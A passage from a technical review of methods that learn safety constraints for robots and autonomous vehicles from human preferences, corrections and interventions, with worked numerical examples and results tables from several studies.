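But the algorithm returns only the most probable constraint, and Papadimitriou and Brown leave using the uncertainty to future work. The posterior is probably also too narrow, because it is computed as if the 10,800 comparisons were independent, although the person made only 180 decisions.

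### Tests with ranked demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown tested the method in four simulated environments. Trained policies supplied the demonstrations, and the team assumed the expert's ratios instead of asking anyone for them. In the simplest test, a point had to reach a goal past two regions with hidden penalties of 10 and 100. Even without margins, the method identified both regions as constrained, while a version without the on-off switches also penalised harmless features. Margins brought the inferred penalties closer to the true ones. The second test used a robot arm and penalties of 20 and 100.

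In the other two environments, the method also had to find where the forbidden region began. The running robots HalfCheetah and Ant received a penalty for going past positions 8 and 10, respectively. The mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, so the inferred boundary was typically within half a unit of the true one. Inverse Constraint Learning, which infers limits from demonstrations alone, had mean squared errors of 70 and 103, equivalent to missing the boundary by 8 to 10 units. It tended to put the boundary near the robot's starting point. The new method was also six to seven times faster.

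The comparison was uneven because the preference method received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, labelled as such, while Inverse Constraint Learning received 200 supposedly good ones, some of which crossed the boundary. Still, the results show that a few labelled bad examples can be very informative when the task reward is known exactly.

The method also learns penalties rather than strict limits.

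### Different goals, one shared limit

Often the designer doesn't know what each person was trying to achieve. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, by Lin and Brown, addresses this case by assuming that people want different things but agree about what is unsafe. The reward behind a person's answers is

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where $z$ stands for her personal goals. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe state and action and zero otherwise.

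If $K$ is large enough, everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. For runs of $L$ steps, this is certain when

$$K>2L\max|r_{\text{user}}|.$$

If a run has 10 steps and the personal reward at each step is between −1 and 1, the worst safe run scores −10 and the best unsafe run scores at most $10-K$. $K$ must therefore be above 20 for every safe run to outscore every unsafe one. With $K=15$, someone could prefer an unsafe run that scores −5 to a safe one that scores −10.

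Lin and Brown used $K=10$ in their experiments because larger penalties kept the robots from exploring. Their segments were 16 or 64 steps long, so for rewards up to 1, the theorem would require a $K$ above 32 or 128, respectively. The method can work without meeting this condition, which guarantees agreement for every possible pair, but some of the simulated people may have preferred an unsafe segment.

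### Why one reward model follows the majority

A simple way to use these preferences is to fit one reward model to everyone's answers and add it to the reward for a new task. With enough data, the model ranks safe runs above unsafe ones if everyone agrees on this, but it also learns the goals of whoever gave the most answers.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the preferences of people with different aims ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over all voters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that the result requires unlimited comparisons and a model that can represent any ranking.

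Suppose one group ranks four drives, from best to worst, as slow, medium, fast and unsafe, while another ranks them as fast, medium, slow and unsafe. The table gives the average number of other drives that each drive beats.

| Drive | Equal amounts of data | Ten times as much from the slow group |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 |
| Fast | 2 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 |

With equal data from each group, the model gives the three safe drives the same score. With ten times as much data from one group, it still ranks the unsafe drive last, but it also scores slow driving higher. If the new task is to drive fast, the learned reward conflicts with that task. Giving that reward less weight would help the car drive fast but would also weaken the only thing that keeps it safe.

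Lin and Brown prove that once one group's share of the data is large enough, the learned ranking matches that group's exactly. For a large set of runs, the share their bound requires can be close to 100%. As the example shows, a much smaller majority already shifts the ranking toward its own.

### Combining skills

Lin and Brown avoid the problem by learning a separate skill for each kind of preference. A neural network reads 16 comparisons made by one person and summarises that person's aims in four numbers. A policy takes these numbers as input and learns to behave as the person would like, so changing the numbers switches it between skills, such as heading for different corners of a map.

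For a new task, a second policy chooses a skill at each step based on the state. Its only objective is to increase the new task's reward, and the skills stay fixed. For example, a ball could reach a point in the middle of a map by switching between skills for reaching the corners. If none of the skills ever takes an unsafe action, switching between them won't produce one. Group size matters much less here, because each group needs only enough data for the network to learn its skill.

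The safety argument assumes that each skill can keep the robot safe from whatever state the previous skill left it in. A car using a skill for fast driving might brake for a bend only at the last moment. If it switches to a skill learned from slow driving just before braking, it may have no safe action left.

Lin and Brown point out that the argument also fails for a limit on total cost. Suppose the limit is 1 over two steps, and one skill has a cost of 1 on the first step only, while another has a cost of 1 on the second step only. Each skill is acceptable alone, but using the first and then the second gives a total of 2. Keeping the same skill for a whole episode would solve this, but the robot could then no longer combine skills within an episode.

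### Six simulated environments

Lin and Brown tested two versions, Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL, in six environments. In three, a ball had to avoid hazards or stay between walls. In the others, a simulated robot had to move in a given direction without going too fast. Two or four kinds of simulated user supplied the preferences. The table gives averages over the six environments, scaled so that a reward of 1 matches a method that knew the true safety reward and a cost of 1 matches a policy trained on the task reward alone.

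| Method | Preferences about | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Nothing | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one learned reward, equal weights | Goals and safety together | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | Goals and safety together | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | Goals and safety together | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward plus learned safety reward | Safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Combining skills removed nearly all the violations with little loss of performance. The method in the last row did even better, so asking about safety separately is preferable when possible.

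These costs are fractions of the violations by a policy trained on the task reward alone, not fractions of an acceptable limit. On HalfCheetah, that policy broke the speed limit about 696 times per episode, so Safe-CPL's cost of 0.018 still meant about 12 violations per episode.

In another test, one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. Averaged over ten weights, the single-reward method's reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93, and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Safe-VPL's reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.92 and its cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03, while Safe-CPL's cost rose from 0.02 to 0.04. When the learned reward had a weight of 0.9, the single-reward method was safe on every task but did well only on those resembling the majority's goal. This result is expected from the Borda count if the groups disagree about goals but agree about safety.

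The method needs several answers from each person. When Lin and Brown used smaller sets of comparisons but kept the total number of comparisons the same, safety got worse. If the network's only information about someone is that she preferred the less dangerous of two unsafe runs, it may infer that she wants to behave that way.

### When people accept different risks

The simulated users in these experiments all had the same penalty for danger. Lin and Brown leave open whether real people share safety criteria, and their condition on $K$ fails when someone would trade some risk for speed. For example, a courier might briefly tailgate if it saved enough time, while a parent with a child in the back would not.

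Combining skills could handle this disagreement worse than a single reward model does. If couriers supply a tenth of the data, the single model will mostly reflect everyone else's preferences and rank tailgating low. But the network that separates people by their aims may learn a separate skill for the couriers that includes tailgating. The second policy is rewarded only for the task, so when the task is to arrive quickly, the reward favors the couriers' skill. The method does discourage unusual skills, which offers some protection against a small group's influence.

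In an appendix, Lin and Brown extend their definition of safety to people who accept different total costs. The shared standard is then the most permissive person's limit. If three passengers would tolerate 0, 2 and 10 close passes per trip, the shared standard is 10, because the eleventh close pass is the first that all three object to. Two of them would already not consider the tenth one safe.

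The method never states a constraint that people could read to find this out. It produces a collection of skills and a policy for choosing between them, which people can judge only by watching the robot. The lack of a separate cost function also makes the result harder to reuse in another robot, as Chirra and colleagues were able to do with RLSF's result. PreSa has the same drawback.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates personal aims from a shared limit and still produces an explicit constraint, but it learns from demonstrations instead of preferences. Its algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different aims. It then looks for states that nobody visited, and forbids such a state if doing so makes the demonstrations from all groups, taken together, sufficiently more probable.

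The test used a six-by-six grid and 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts, one of whom liked grass and the other rocks. Neither could enter the water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares that neither expert had visited. The test is tiny, and this mistake is common among methods that learn from demonstrations. But the algorithm produces a map, so anyone who knows the terrain can see which squares are wrong before a robot uses it.

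## Driving studies with human participants

In the highway experiments with RLSF and PbCRL, a script labeled drives as safe or unsafe. In driving studies with human participants, the car usually learns something other than an unknown safety limit, such as how a passenger likes it to follow a known traffic rule or which gaps a driver tends to leave. Researchers seldom ask drivers afterwards whether the car has learned the limit they had in mind.

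### A traffic rule with adjustable weights

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a rule that the designer already knows. They write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as position and speed. The symbol $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on", $\Diamond$ means "at some moment from now on" and $\wedge$ means "and". If $d$ is the distance left to a stop sign and $v$ is the car's speed, their rule is

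$$\Diamond\Box\,(d \ge 0 \,\wedge\, v = 0)\;\wedge\;\Box\,(v \ge 0).$$

The car has to halt before the sign and stay there until the recording ends, and it may never reverse.

Each drive gets a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the drive follows the rule and negative if it breaks it. The score for the condition $d \ge 0$ is $d$, so a car that halts 3 metres before the sign scores 3. "And" and "at every moment" take the lowest of the scores they combine, while "at some moment" takes the highest. The condition $v = 0$ can never score above zero, so the program scores it as plus infinity when it is true and minus infinity when it is false. The ban on reversing needs similar treatment, although the paper doesn't mention it, because otherwise every car that stops would score zero.

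To personalise the rule, the program multiplies each part's score by a positive weight. Suppose one drive halts after 5 seconds, 2 metres before the sign, and another halts after 8 seconds, 3 metres before it. With every weight at 1, they score 2 and 3. If the passenger prefers the first drive, the program can halve the weight on being stationary from 8 seconds onwards. The scores are then 2 and 1.5, so the first drive ranks higher.

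A drive that halts a metre past the stop sign scores −1 with a weight of 1 and −0.01 with a weight of 0.01. No positive weight can make its score positive, and weighting several scores doesn't change whether the highest or lowest of them is positive or negative. Every drive that keeps the rule therefore outranks every drive that breaks it. If someone prefers a rolling stop to a full one, the program can't reproduce that answer and fits as many of the others as possible.

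### Fifty choices at two crossings

Eight people took part in a pilot study with two simulated scenarios, the stop sign and a crossing with a pedestrian on it. For each scenario, each person compared 50 pairs of drives and chose one drive from each pair. All the drives obeyed the rule. The program trained on 35 pairs and predicted the person's choices on the other 15. To train, it tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the set that matched the person's choices on the most training pairs. The team repeated this for ten random splits per person.

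| Scenario | Weighted rule | Bradley-Terry model | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

At the stop sign, the weighted rule led the Bradley-Terry model by only about a fifth of a question per 15-question test. The lead was much larger in an earlier draft, *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, at 71% against 58%. That draft had only four participants, and the team later gave the competing methods better information about each drive, including its unweighted score under the rule. Much of the original lead may have come from having that information rather than from the weights.

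The methods differed more when one drive was illegal. The team trained each method on one participant's answers about legal drives, then tested it on 100 pairs, each with one legal and one illegal drive. The Bradley-Terry model chose the legal drive in 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. After also training on 50 mixed pairs, they reached 87% and 100%, respectively. The weighted rule necessarily scored 100% both times. But the legal drive always counted as the right answer, so the test doesn't show what the participant thought of rolling stops.

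None of the participants saw a car drive with their weights, because Karagulle and colleagues had not yet built a controller that used them. The team also found that even 50 comparisons could be overwhelming, whereas PbCRL used 20,000 queries for each highway task. In a follow-up, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues reduced the number of questions by selecting them during learning (*Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024).

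### What the weights cannot express

The weights adjust behaviour within a known constraint but can't identify an unknown one. If a passenger feels that stopping half a metre from the sign is unsafe, the program can rank such a stop below other legal ones but can't forbid it. If she wants the car to slow down for a child on the pavement and the rule covers only people on the crossing, no weights can represent that wish.

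Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, argue that the rule should stay fixed because users can't always judge safety, and learning from their mistakes could be fatal. They also replace random sampling with an exact solver that finds the weights satisfying the most answers. Their argument for a fixed rule is strong for a rule like stopping at a stop sign, but it also means the program can't learn from a passenger who has noticed a danger the rule leaves out.

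Some preferences among legal drives also can't be represented by any choice of weights. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that two margins must both stay above zero, and four drives with margins of (8, ⅛), (2, ½), (½, 2) and (⅛, 8). A drive's score is the lower of its two weighted margins, so only six of the 24 possible rankings can occur (the paper reports seven). No weights fit someone who likes the first and last drives best. Writing the same rule twice with "or" in between leaves its meaning unchanged but makes all 24 rankings possible. A designer could therefore write a correct traffic rule in a form that can't represent some passengers' preferences.

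### A push and a remark

Steering corrections can be ambiguous. Suppose a car is about to pass close to a traffic cone, and the driver steers away from it towards a puddle. She probably wants to avoid the cone, but she might steer the same way if she wanted to drive near puddles. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) combines the correction with what the driver says while making it.

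The car plans with MPC to maximise a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as speed and the distances to cones, puddles and other cars. When the driver speaks, a language model reads a transcript of the remark together with a description of the scene and of what the correction changed. It estimates which features she is talking about, how their weights should change and how confident it is. The program then updates the weight $\theta_i$ of each feature:

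$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}.$$

$\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change the correction made to feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the weight change the language model suggests. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model is confident. $\Lambda_i$ measures how strongly the weight resists change, and it is low for features the driver mentioned and high for the rest.

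This Bayesian update gives the most probable weights, assuming that the weights start near their current values, that people correct the car towards higher reward, and that the language model's suggestion equals the change the driver wants plus random error.

In the example, the correction moves the car one unit further from the cone and one unit closer to the puddle. The table shows the resulting changes for some illustrative settings.

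| Feedback | Settings for the cone | Settings for the puddle | Change in cone weight | Change in puddle weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | $\Lambda=1$ | $\Lambda=1$ | +1 | −1 |
| With "Stay away from the cone" | $\Lambda=1,\ \sigma^2=0.25,\ \mu=2$ | $\Lambda=100,\ \sigma^2=1,\ \mu=0$ | +1.8 | −0.01 |
| With "Stay away!" | $\Lambda=1,\ \sigma^2=4,\ \mu=0.5$ | $\Lambda=1,\ \sigma^2=4,\ \mu=0.5$ | +0.9 | −0.7 |

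The car learns to seek out puddles as much as to avoid cones when it learns from the correction alone. Adding the clear remark almost removes this error, but adding the vague one leaves most of it.

### Simulated drivers and real ones

According to its abstract, QuickLAP reduces the error in the learned reward by over 70%, a figure that comes from simulated users whose corrections and remarks were generated from known weights. On a two-lane road with a cone and a puddle, the error fell from 0.594 with corrections alone to 0.076 with QuickLAP (87%). In a simulated robot-arm task, it fell from 0.102 to 0.044 (only 56%).

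With 15 real drivers at a steering wheel, QuickLAP's error was 0.46, about 21% lower than the 0.58 for corrections alone. A version that used only language to update the weights did about as well as the full method in simulation, but its error with real drivers was 0.57. People often spoke indirectly, for example by telling the car to move to the right lane, which didn't correspond to any one feature. One driver told the car to stay away from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it.

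The drivers ranked QuickLAP highest of the three methods, with an average of 2.53 on a scale where 3 is best, compared with 1.67 for corrections alone. They also found it more understandable and more collaborative, though not significantly easier to use or more predictable. In a pilot study with 12 expert users and a robot arm, both methods that used language had lower errors than corrections alone.

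In both studies, however, participants first saw the behaviour they were supposed to teach, so the error measures how well they passed on a preference the researchers chose. The result is easy to grade, but it doesn't show whether the car would have learned a driver's own idea of a safe distance.

### From a reward to a limit

QuickLAP learns a reward, so a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh what the driver said about the cone. Turning the remark into a limit would require a constraint on distance from the cone, such as $m - d_{\text{cone}} \le 0$, with a learned minimum distance $m$. The features the language model picks as relevant could help determine which distance to constrain. But "Stay away from the cone" contains no number, so $m$ would have to come from further corrections, as in hypothesis space cutting, or from safety labels. The system would also have to distinguish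 a prohibition from a mild preference, since a driver who asks for a little more room may not mind if the car sometimes comes closer.

Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly 3 to 6 seconds in the studies. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about 60 to 120 metres in that time, so the system would often learn from a remark too late to respond to the cone that prompted it. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to reduce the delay to less than a second.

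### Margins inferred from driving logs

*PEDRA* (Tian and Shi, 2026) learns something closer to a spatial limit, a personal margin that the car keeps in front, behind and on each side. The data came from anonymous recordings of people driving in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Tian and Shi selected the three recordings that differed most in how much risk the driver took, and used up to 15 minutes of each.

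The program takes the smallest gaps at the front, rear, left and right of the car during a short stretch of driving as the space the driver used. A neural network learns to predict these four gaps from the driver's recent behaviour, and the resulting margins widen on any side where the current risk is high. The front margin can't fall below the distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for safe driving. The minimum is 1 metre at the rear and at least 0.8 metres on the left and right.

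Nobody asked the drivers whether the margins were right. A driver may have accepted a small gap, or another car may have cut in and forced it on her. Even a driver who chose the gap might want more room as a passenger, as Basu and colleagues found.

Tian and Shi instead measured the cosine similarity between predicted and observed gaps, which depends on their proportions but not on their size. If a driver leaves 20 metres in front, 15 behind and 1.5 on each side, a prediction of exactly half those distances gets the maximum score of 1. A prediction with the correct distances in front and behind but only 0.8 metres on each side would score 0.999. The similarity rose from 0.787 with 5 minutes of data to 0.873 with 15. The abstract gives 0.72 for 5 minutes, but that is the score for the planner without personalisation, which also exceeds the paper's 0.7 threshold for a strong match. The paper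 doesn't describe any human driving on the test routes, so the observed gaps there may have been the car's own rather than a human driver's.

The margins affected how the car drove. On 220 difficult simulated routes, the car broke RSS distances in 22.9% of frames without them, 15.5% with the riskiest driver's margins and 3.1% with the most cautious driver's. But they weren't a strict limit, because the car blended its planned action with a safer one as the threat increased. On the 44 most dangerous routes, the car with the riskiest driver's margins broke RSS distances in 30.3% of frames and had a collision rate of 85.3%. Tian and Shi regard this as faithful to the driver's style, but it's hard to believe that the driver meant it as a safety limit.

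### Learning from takeovers

In the largest of these studies, drivers judged what the car had learned from them. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026) tested a cruise control that adjusts its speed to bends and speed limits. Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a winding 4.5-kilometre road in a moving simulator. They could press a pedal or change the set speed at any time, and the adaptive version of the cruise control used these interventions to plan its speed at the same place on the next drive.

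The program is based on the assumption that people react late and overreact, so it applies a pedal correction slightly earlier on the road and averages the driver's speed with the planned one. If the planned speed was 80 kilometres an hour and the driver accelerated to 90, the planned speed next time would be about 85. Changes to the set speed carry over in full.

Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 out of 5 with the standard system to 4.27 with the adaptive one, and 40 of the 43 drivers preferred the adaptive system's speeds. The share of time drivers spent intervening fell from 54.68% to 22.97%. Everyone used the standard system first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The adaptive system also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found it irritating to undo what it had learned.

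These results are good evidence that the car learned speeds its own drivers liked, but they don't show that it learned a safety limit. A driver may accelerate because the car is too slow for her taste, and the learned speeds apply only to places she has already driven through. The standard system always obeyed the displayed speed limit, but the adaptive system could exceed it, which a weighted traffic rule would have prevented.

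Other studies mix safety with personal preference in the same way. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students took over when the car's predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, so a takeover alone doesn't show which reason applied. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) used takeovers to train a real vehicle, which could complete its route without help after 80,000 training steps. The study measured takeovers and safety costs, but not whether the car kept to a particular driver's limit.

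Research on driving style often uses human data without asking people about safety. *STAGE* (2026) uses recordings of people driving in a simulator to learn a scale from conservative to aggressive, which a user can set with a slider. In *Drive My Way* (2026), evaluators judged whether a car's behaviour reflected particular drivers' habits. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) uses 22 real laps of a test track to build a simulated labeller, which replaces people in answering the comparisons.

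### Testing the driver's own limit

The four main studies used quite different evidence that the car had learned the right thing.

| Study | Human input | What the car learned | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karagulle and colleagues | 8 people's choices between legal drives | A ranking of legal drives | Predicting each person's other choices |
| Abi Nader and colleagues | 15 drivers' corrections and remarks | A reward | Comparison with a behaviour set by the researchers, and drivers' ratings |
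| Tian and Shi | 3 selected driving records | Four margins | Similarity to observed gaps |
| Schwager and colleagues | 43 drivers' interventions | Speeds along one road | The same drivers' satisfaction |

Of the four studies, only Tian and Shi's reports margins that resemble an inferred safety limit, and it is also the only one in which drivers made no judgments. Schwager and colleagues came closest to asking drivers what they wanted, but their study concerned speed on a familiar road.

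Researchers could test a learned safety limit directly without knowing the true cost function. After a car has learned a driver's following distance at one speed, they could show the driver examples of driving at a higher speed, with a range of gaps in random order, and ask which are acceptable. If the driver rejects gaps that the learned limit allows, the limit is wrong.

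## How people really answer, and what their errors do to the constraint

A driver who calls one recording safer than another may mean that it contained less danger, or that the car handled the danger better. Nearly all methods that learn from comparisons, including PbCRL, assume she means the amount of danger, so they add up the cost of each step and compare the totals. If she is judging the driving instead, the program can learn the wrong constraint even if she never makes a mistake.

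### Danger or driving

Researchers call the sum of what happened in a segment its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge a segment by its regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. They define regret with rewards. In terms of cost, a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_L$ has

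$$\text{regret} = C + M(s_L) - M(s_0),$$

where $C$ is the cost during the segment and $M(s)$ is the lowest total cost that anyone could still achieve from state $s$.

Suppose one driver rounds a bend, sees a stopped lorry in the lane, brakes at once and halts just short of it. Another driver, on an empty road, drifts over the centre line for a moment. Both cars end up out of danger. The emergency stop has a cost of 3, which no driver could have reduced, and the drift has an avoidable cost of 1. If people judge by total cost, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 12% chance that someone prefers the emergency stop. If they judge by regret, which counts only avoidable cost, the chance is 73%.

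The end of a segment matters too. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and a second car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The partial return includes the scrape but not the coming crash, so it is higher for the car that is about to hit the wall.

When results depend on chance, regret excludes the effect of luck. Suppose a car that overtakes on a blind bend gains 11 points if the road is clear and loses 10 if it isn't, with equal chances. Overtaking is worth the risk on average, but it wouldn't be if the gain were 9 points. Error-free answers based on outcomes (partial return) would be the same in both cases, because people prefer a successful overtaking to staying behind, and staying behind to a collision. Error-free answers based on regret would favour overtaking only in the first case. Knox and colleagues use a similar gamble to prove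 that answers based on partial return can lack information that answers based on regret contain.

The two accounts agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and each action has a predictable result (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025). The choice between them therefore matters less if a designer shows both cars handling the same situation from start to finish.

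### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants learned to steer a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the team removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 participants remained.

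Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. Their choices depended on where a segment started and ended as well as on what the van earned along the way. Learning with the regret model also produced policies that better matched the task. Without the extra pairs collected purely to help the partial-return model, its policy did worse than moving at random.

This is good evidence about how people judge a small, predictable world when they know how much every outcome is worth. Someone teaching an unknown safety limit doesn't have that information. The team also discarded the answers of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That is sensible in a study of how attentive people judge, but a robot's designer may have no known correct answers to use for finding careless labellers.

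Regret also assumes that people can recognise the best available behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) makes the weaker assumption that people judge a segment by its partial return plus the return they expect afterwards. Suppose a passenger thinks the car can stop in 20 metres when it needs 40. A segment that ends 30 metres from a stationary lorry looks fine to her, even though she wants to avoid a collision. A program that assumes her belief is correct will learn that 30 metres is enough.

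*SP3O* (2026) offers another intermediate account, in which people use a segment to infer how that particular car is likely to keep driving. If the car has ignored two red lights, they expect it to ignore the next one.

| Account | What the person weighs | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Danger during the segment | Only what she sees |
| *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* | That danger plus what she believes will follow | Nothing more, but her belief may be wrong |
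| *SP3O* | That danger plus what this car is likely to do next | How this car drives |
| Regret | Danger beyond what the best driving would have involved | What the best driving would have been |

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers can also influence which account people follow, through training and the wording of the questions. For a safety limit, people asked "Which car came closer to causing harm?" would probably judge the amount of danger, while people asked "Which car drove more safely?" would be more likely to judge the driving.

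### What regret does to a threshold

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose based on regret but the learner assumes they choose based on partial return. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* notes that maximising the mislearned reward still leads to an equivalent optimal policy, so the mistake can be harmless for a task reward. It matters more for a safety limit, which compares a total with a fixed threshold.

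Suppose the threshold is 20. One run starts in thick fog, where the best driving has a cost of 24, and the car's cost is 25. Another starts on a clear road, where the best driving has no cost, and the car's cost is 15. The regrets are 1 and 15, so a person who judges by regret prefers the foggy run. If her safety labels follow total cost, she will call the foggy run unsafe and the clear one safe, and no cost function can fit both her comparison and her labels.

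If her labels also follow regret, her answers are consistent, but the learned constraint will allow any danger, however great, that good driving could not have avoided. This matters less when every run starts in the same situation, because regret then differs from total cost only by a constant, which the labels can correct for.

Lin and Brown's crowd experiments compared two methods, one based on each account. Each method was given simulated answers that followed its own account, so the similar results don't show what happens when a method is based on the wrong one.

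### Why a person steps in

A program that learns from interventions has to make assumptions about what prompted them. In the formula that Poletti and colleagues used, a supervisor stops the robot because of the danger she expects ahead. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, assume that she reacts to mistakes the robot has already made. If she hasn't stopped it before step $\tau$, she does so then with probability

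$$1-\exp\Big(-\kappa\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\rho^{\,\tau-t}\,\Delta_t\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how far the action at step $t$ fell short of the best one, $\kappa$ is how unforgiving she is, and $\rho$ is how slowly she forgets. With $\kappa=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, a single mistake of size 1 leads her to stop the robot with probability 0.63 at once, 0.39 a step later and 0.22 a step after that, even if it has driven perfectly since. A program that expected her to look ahead would wrongly conclude there was danger ahead of the robot. Baur and colleagues simulated their feedback, so their experiments don't show which description fits people better. For pairwise comparisons, they still assume that people judge by the sum of rewards.

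MILE, the method Bıyık describes, accounts for what the person expects the robot to do. In the simplest version, she intervenes with probability $\Phi(G-c)$, where $G$ is how much better she expects her own action to be than the robot's, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $G=2$ and $c=1$, the probability is 84%. If she wrongly expects the car to brake by itself, $G$ is zero and the probability falls to 16%. If she then doesn't intervene, it is because she misplaced her trust in the car, but MILE treats her inaction as mild approval.

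Showing people the robot's plan can reduce this kind of misunderstanding. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, participants saw the car's predicted path on the screen and practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row, which is far more preparation than most passengers will have had.

Real corrections also vary in timing and strength. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues ignores the size of a push, but the direction of a small push is less reliable. If someone moves the gripper 5 millimetres and the measurement is off by 5 millimetres sideways, the recorded direction is wrong by 45 degrees. For a push of 50 millimetres, the same error shifts the direction by about 6 degrees.

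A late correction can also lead to a wrong inference. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres in the second its driver takes to react. If the program matches her correction to the plan at the end of that second, it will treat that plan as one she still considered safe, even though it may be the plan she was trying to prevent.

### One wrong push

Across the two games and the water-pouring task, 44 of 375 trials failed. Xie and colleagues say the main reason was wrong cuts of the hypothesis space, and that failed drone trials usually contained too many wrong corrections. In one drone trial, a participant began by mistakenly pushing the drone up, although it usually had to come down to get through the gate, and never managed to correct its flight.

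The diner with a limit of 7.5 shows why recovery is so hard. Suppose the robot first plans to stop the tray at 7.27 and she waves it forward by mistake. The robot then keeps only limits between 8 and 12, guesses 10, and plans to stop at 8.59, past her limit. She correctly waves it back, but the robot assumes she corrects it before the tray passes her limit, so it rules out every limit below 8.59. However often she waves it back after that, the tray will never stop short of about 7.71. Without the mistake, it would have settled near 6.86. The misspecification test does not detect the problem, because the final guess is more than three units from either end of the original range.

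The same mistake does much less harm later. After three correct waves, the range is only 7.45 to 7.63, so a wrong one would move the guess by less than 0.2. A robot could therefore ask people to confirm their first few corrections.

Xie and colleagues suggest two remedies, neither of which they tested. One is a slack term $\epsilon$, which would relax the assumption about the average correction $\bar a$ to

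$$\langle \bar a,\,-\nabla B(\xi,\theta_H)\rangle + \epsilon \ge 0.$$

The robot would then keep a constraint under which the push was only slightly wrong. But to keep the diner's true limit of 7.5 despite her mistaken wave, it would need a slack $\epsilon$ of at least 11.8. With $\epsilon$ above 5.46, a correct backward wave from the same position would no longer rule out any of the higher limits. Slack can tolerate a push that is a little off, but enough slack to tolerate one in the opposite direction would make correct pushes useless. Slack would also make the size of a push matter again unless the program scaled every push to the same length. It would not help with late corrections, because it leaves the safety inequality unchanged.

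The other remedy is to screen out mistakes statistically before cutting. If a person who is right nine times out of ten corrects each plan three times and the robot follows the majority, the chance that all 16 cuts are correct rises from 19% to 63%. But that takes 48 pushes, almost twice the limit in the drone game, and the calculation assumes that the person's mistakes are independent. Someone who misjudges the drone's height may push it the wrong way all three times.

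### How far other answers dilute a mistake

In RLSF, each label on a single state is one vote on whether that state is safe, so a wrong label doesn't permanently rule the state out. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, an unsafe state with three labels has about a 3% chance of counting as safe. If 30% are wrong, the chance rises to 22%, and the state needs about 21 labels to bring it back to 3%. Unsafe states that the robot rarely visits may never get that many.

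Li and colleagues tested PbCRL and PPO-BT with random errors in the preference labels. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true costs.

| Wrong labels | Goal: PbCRL | Goal: PPO-BT | Blocked road: PbCRL | Blocked road: PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

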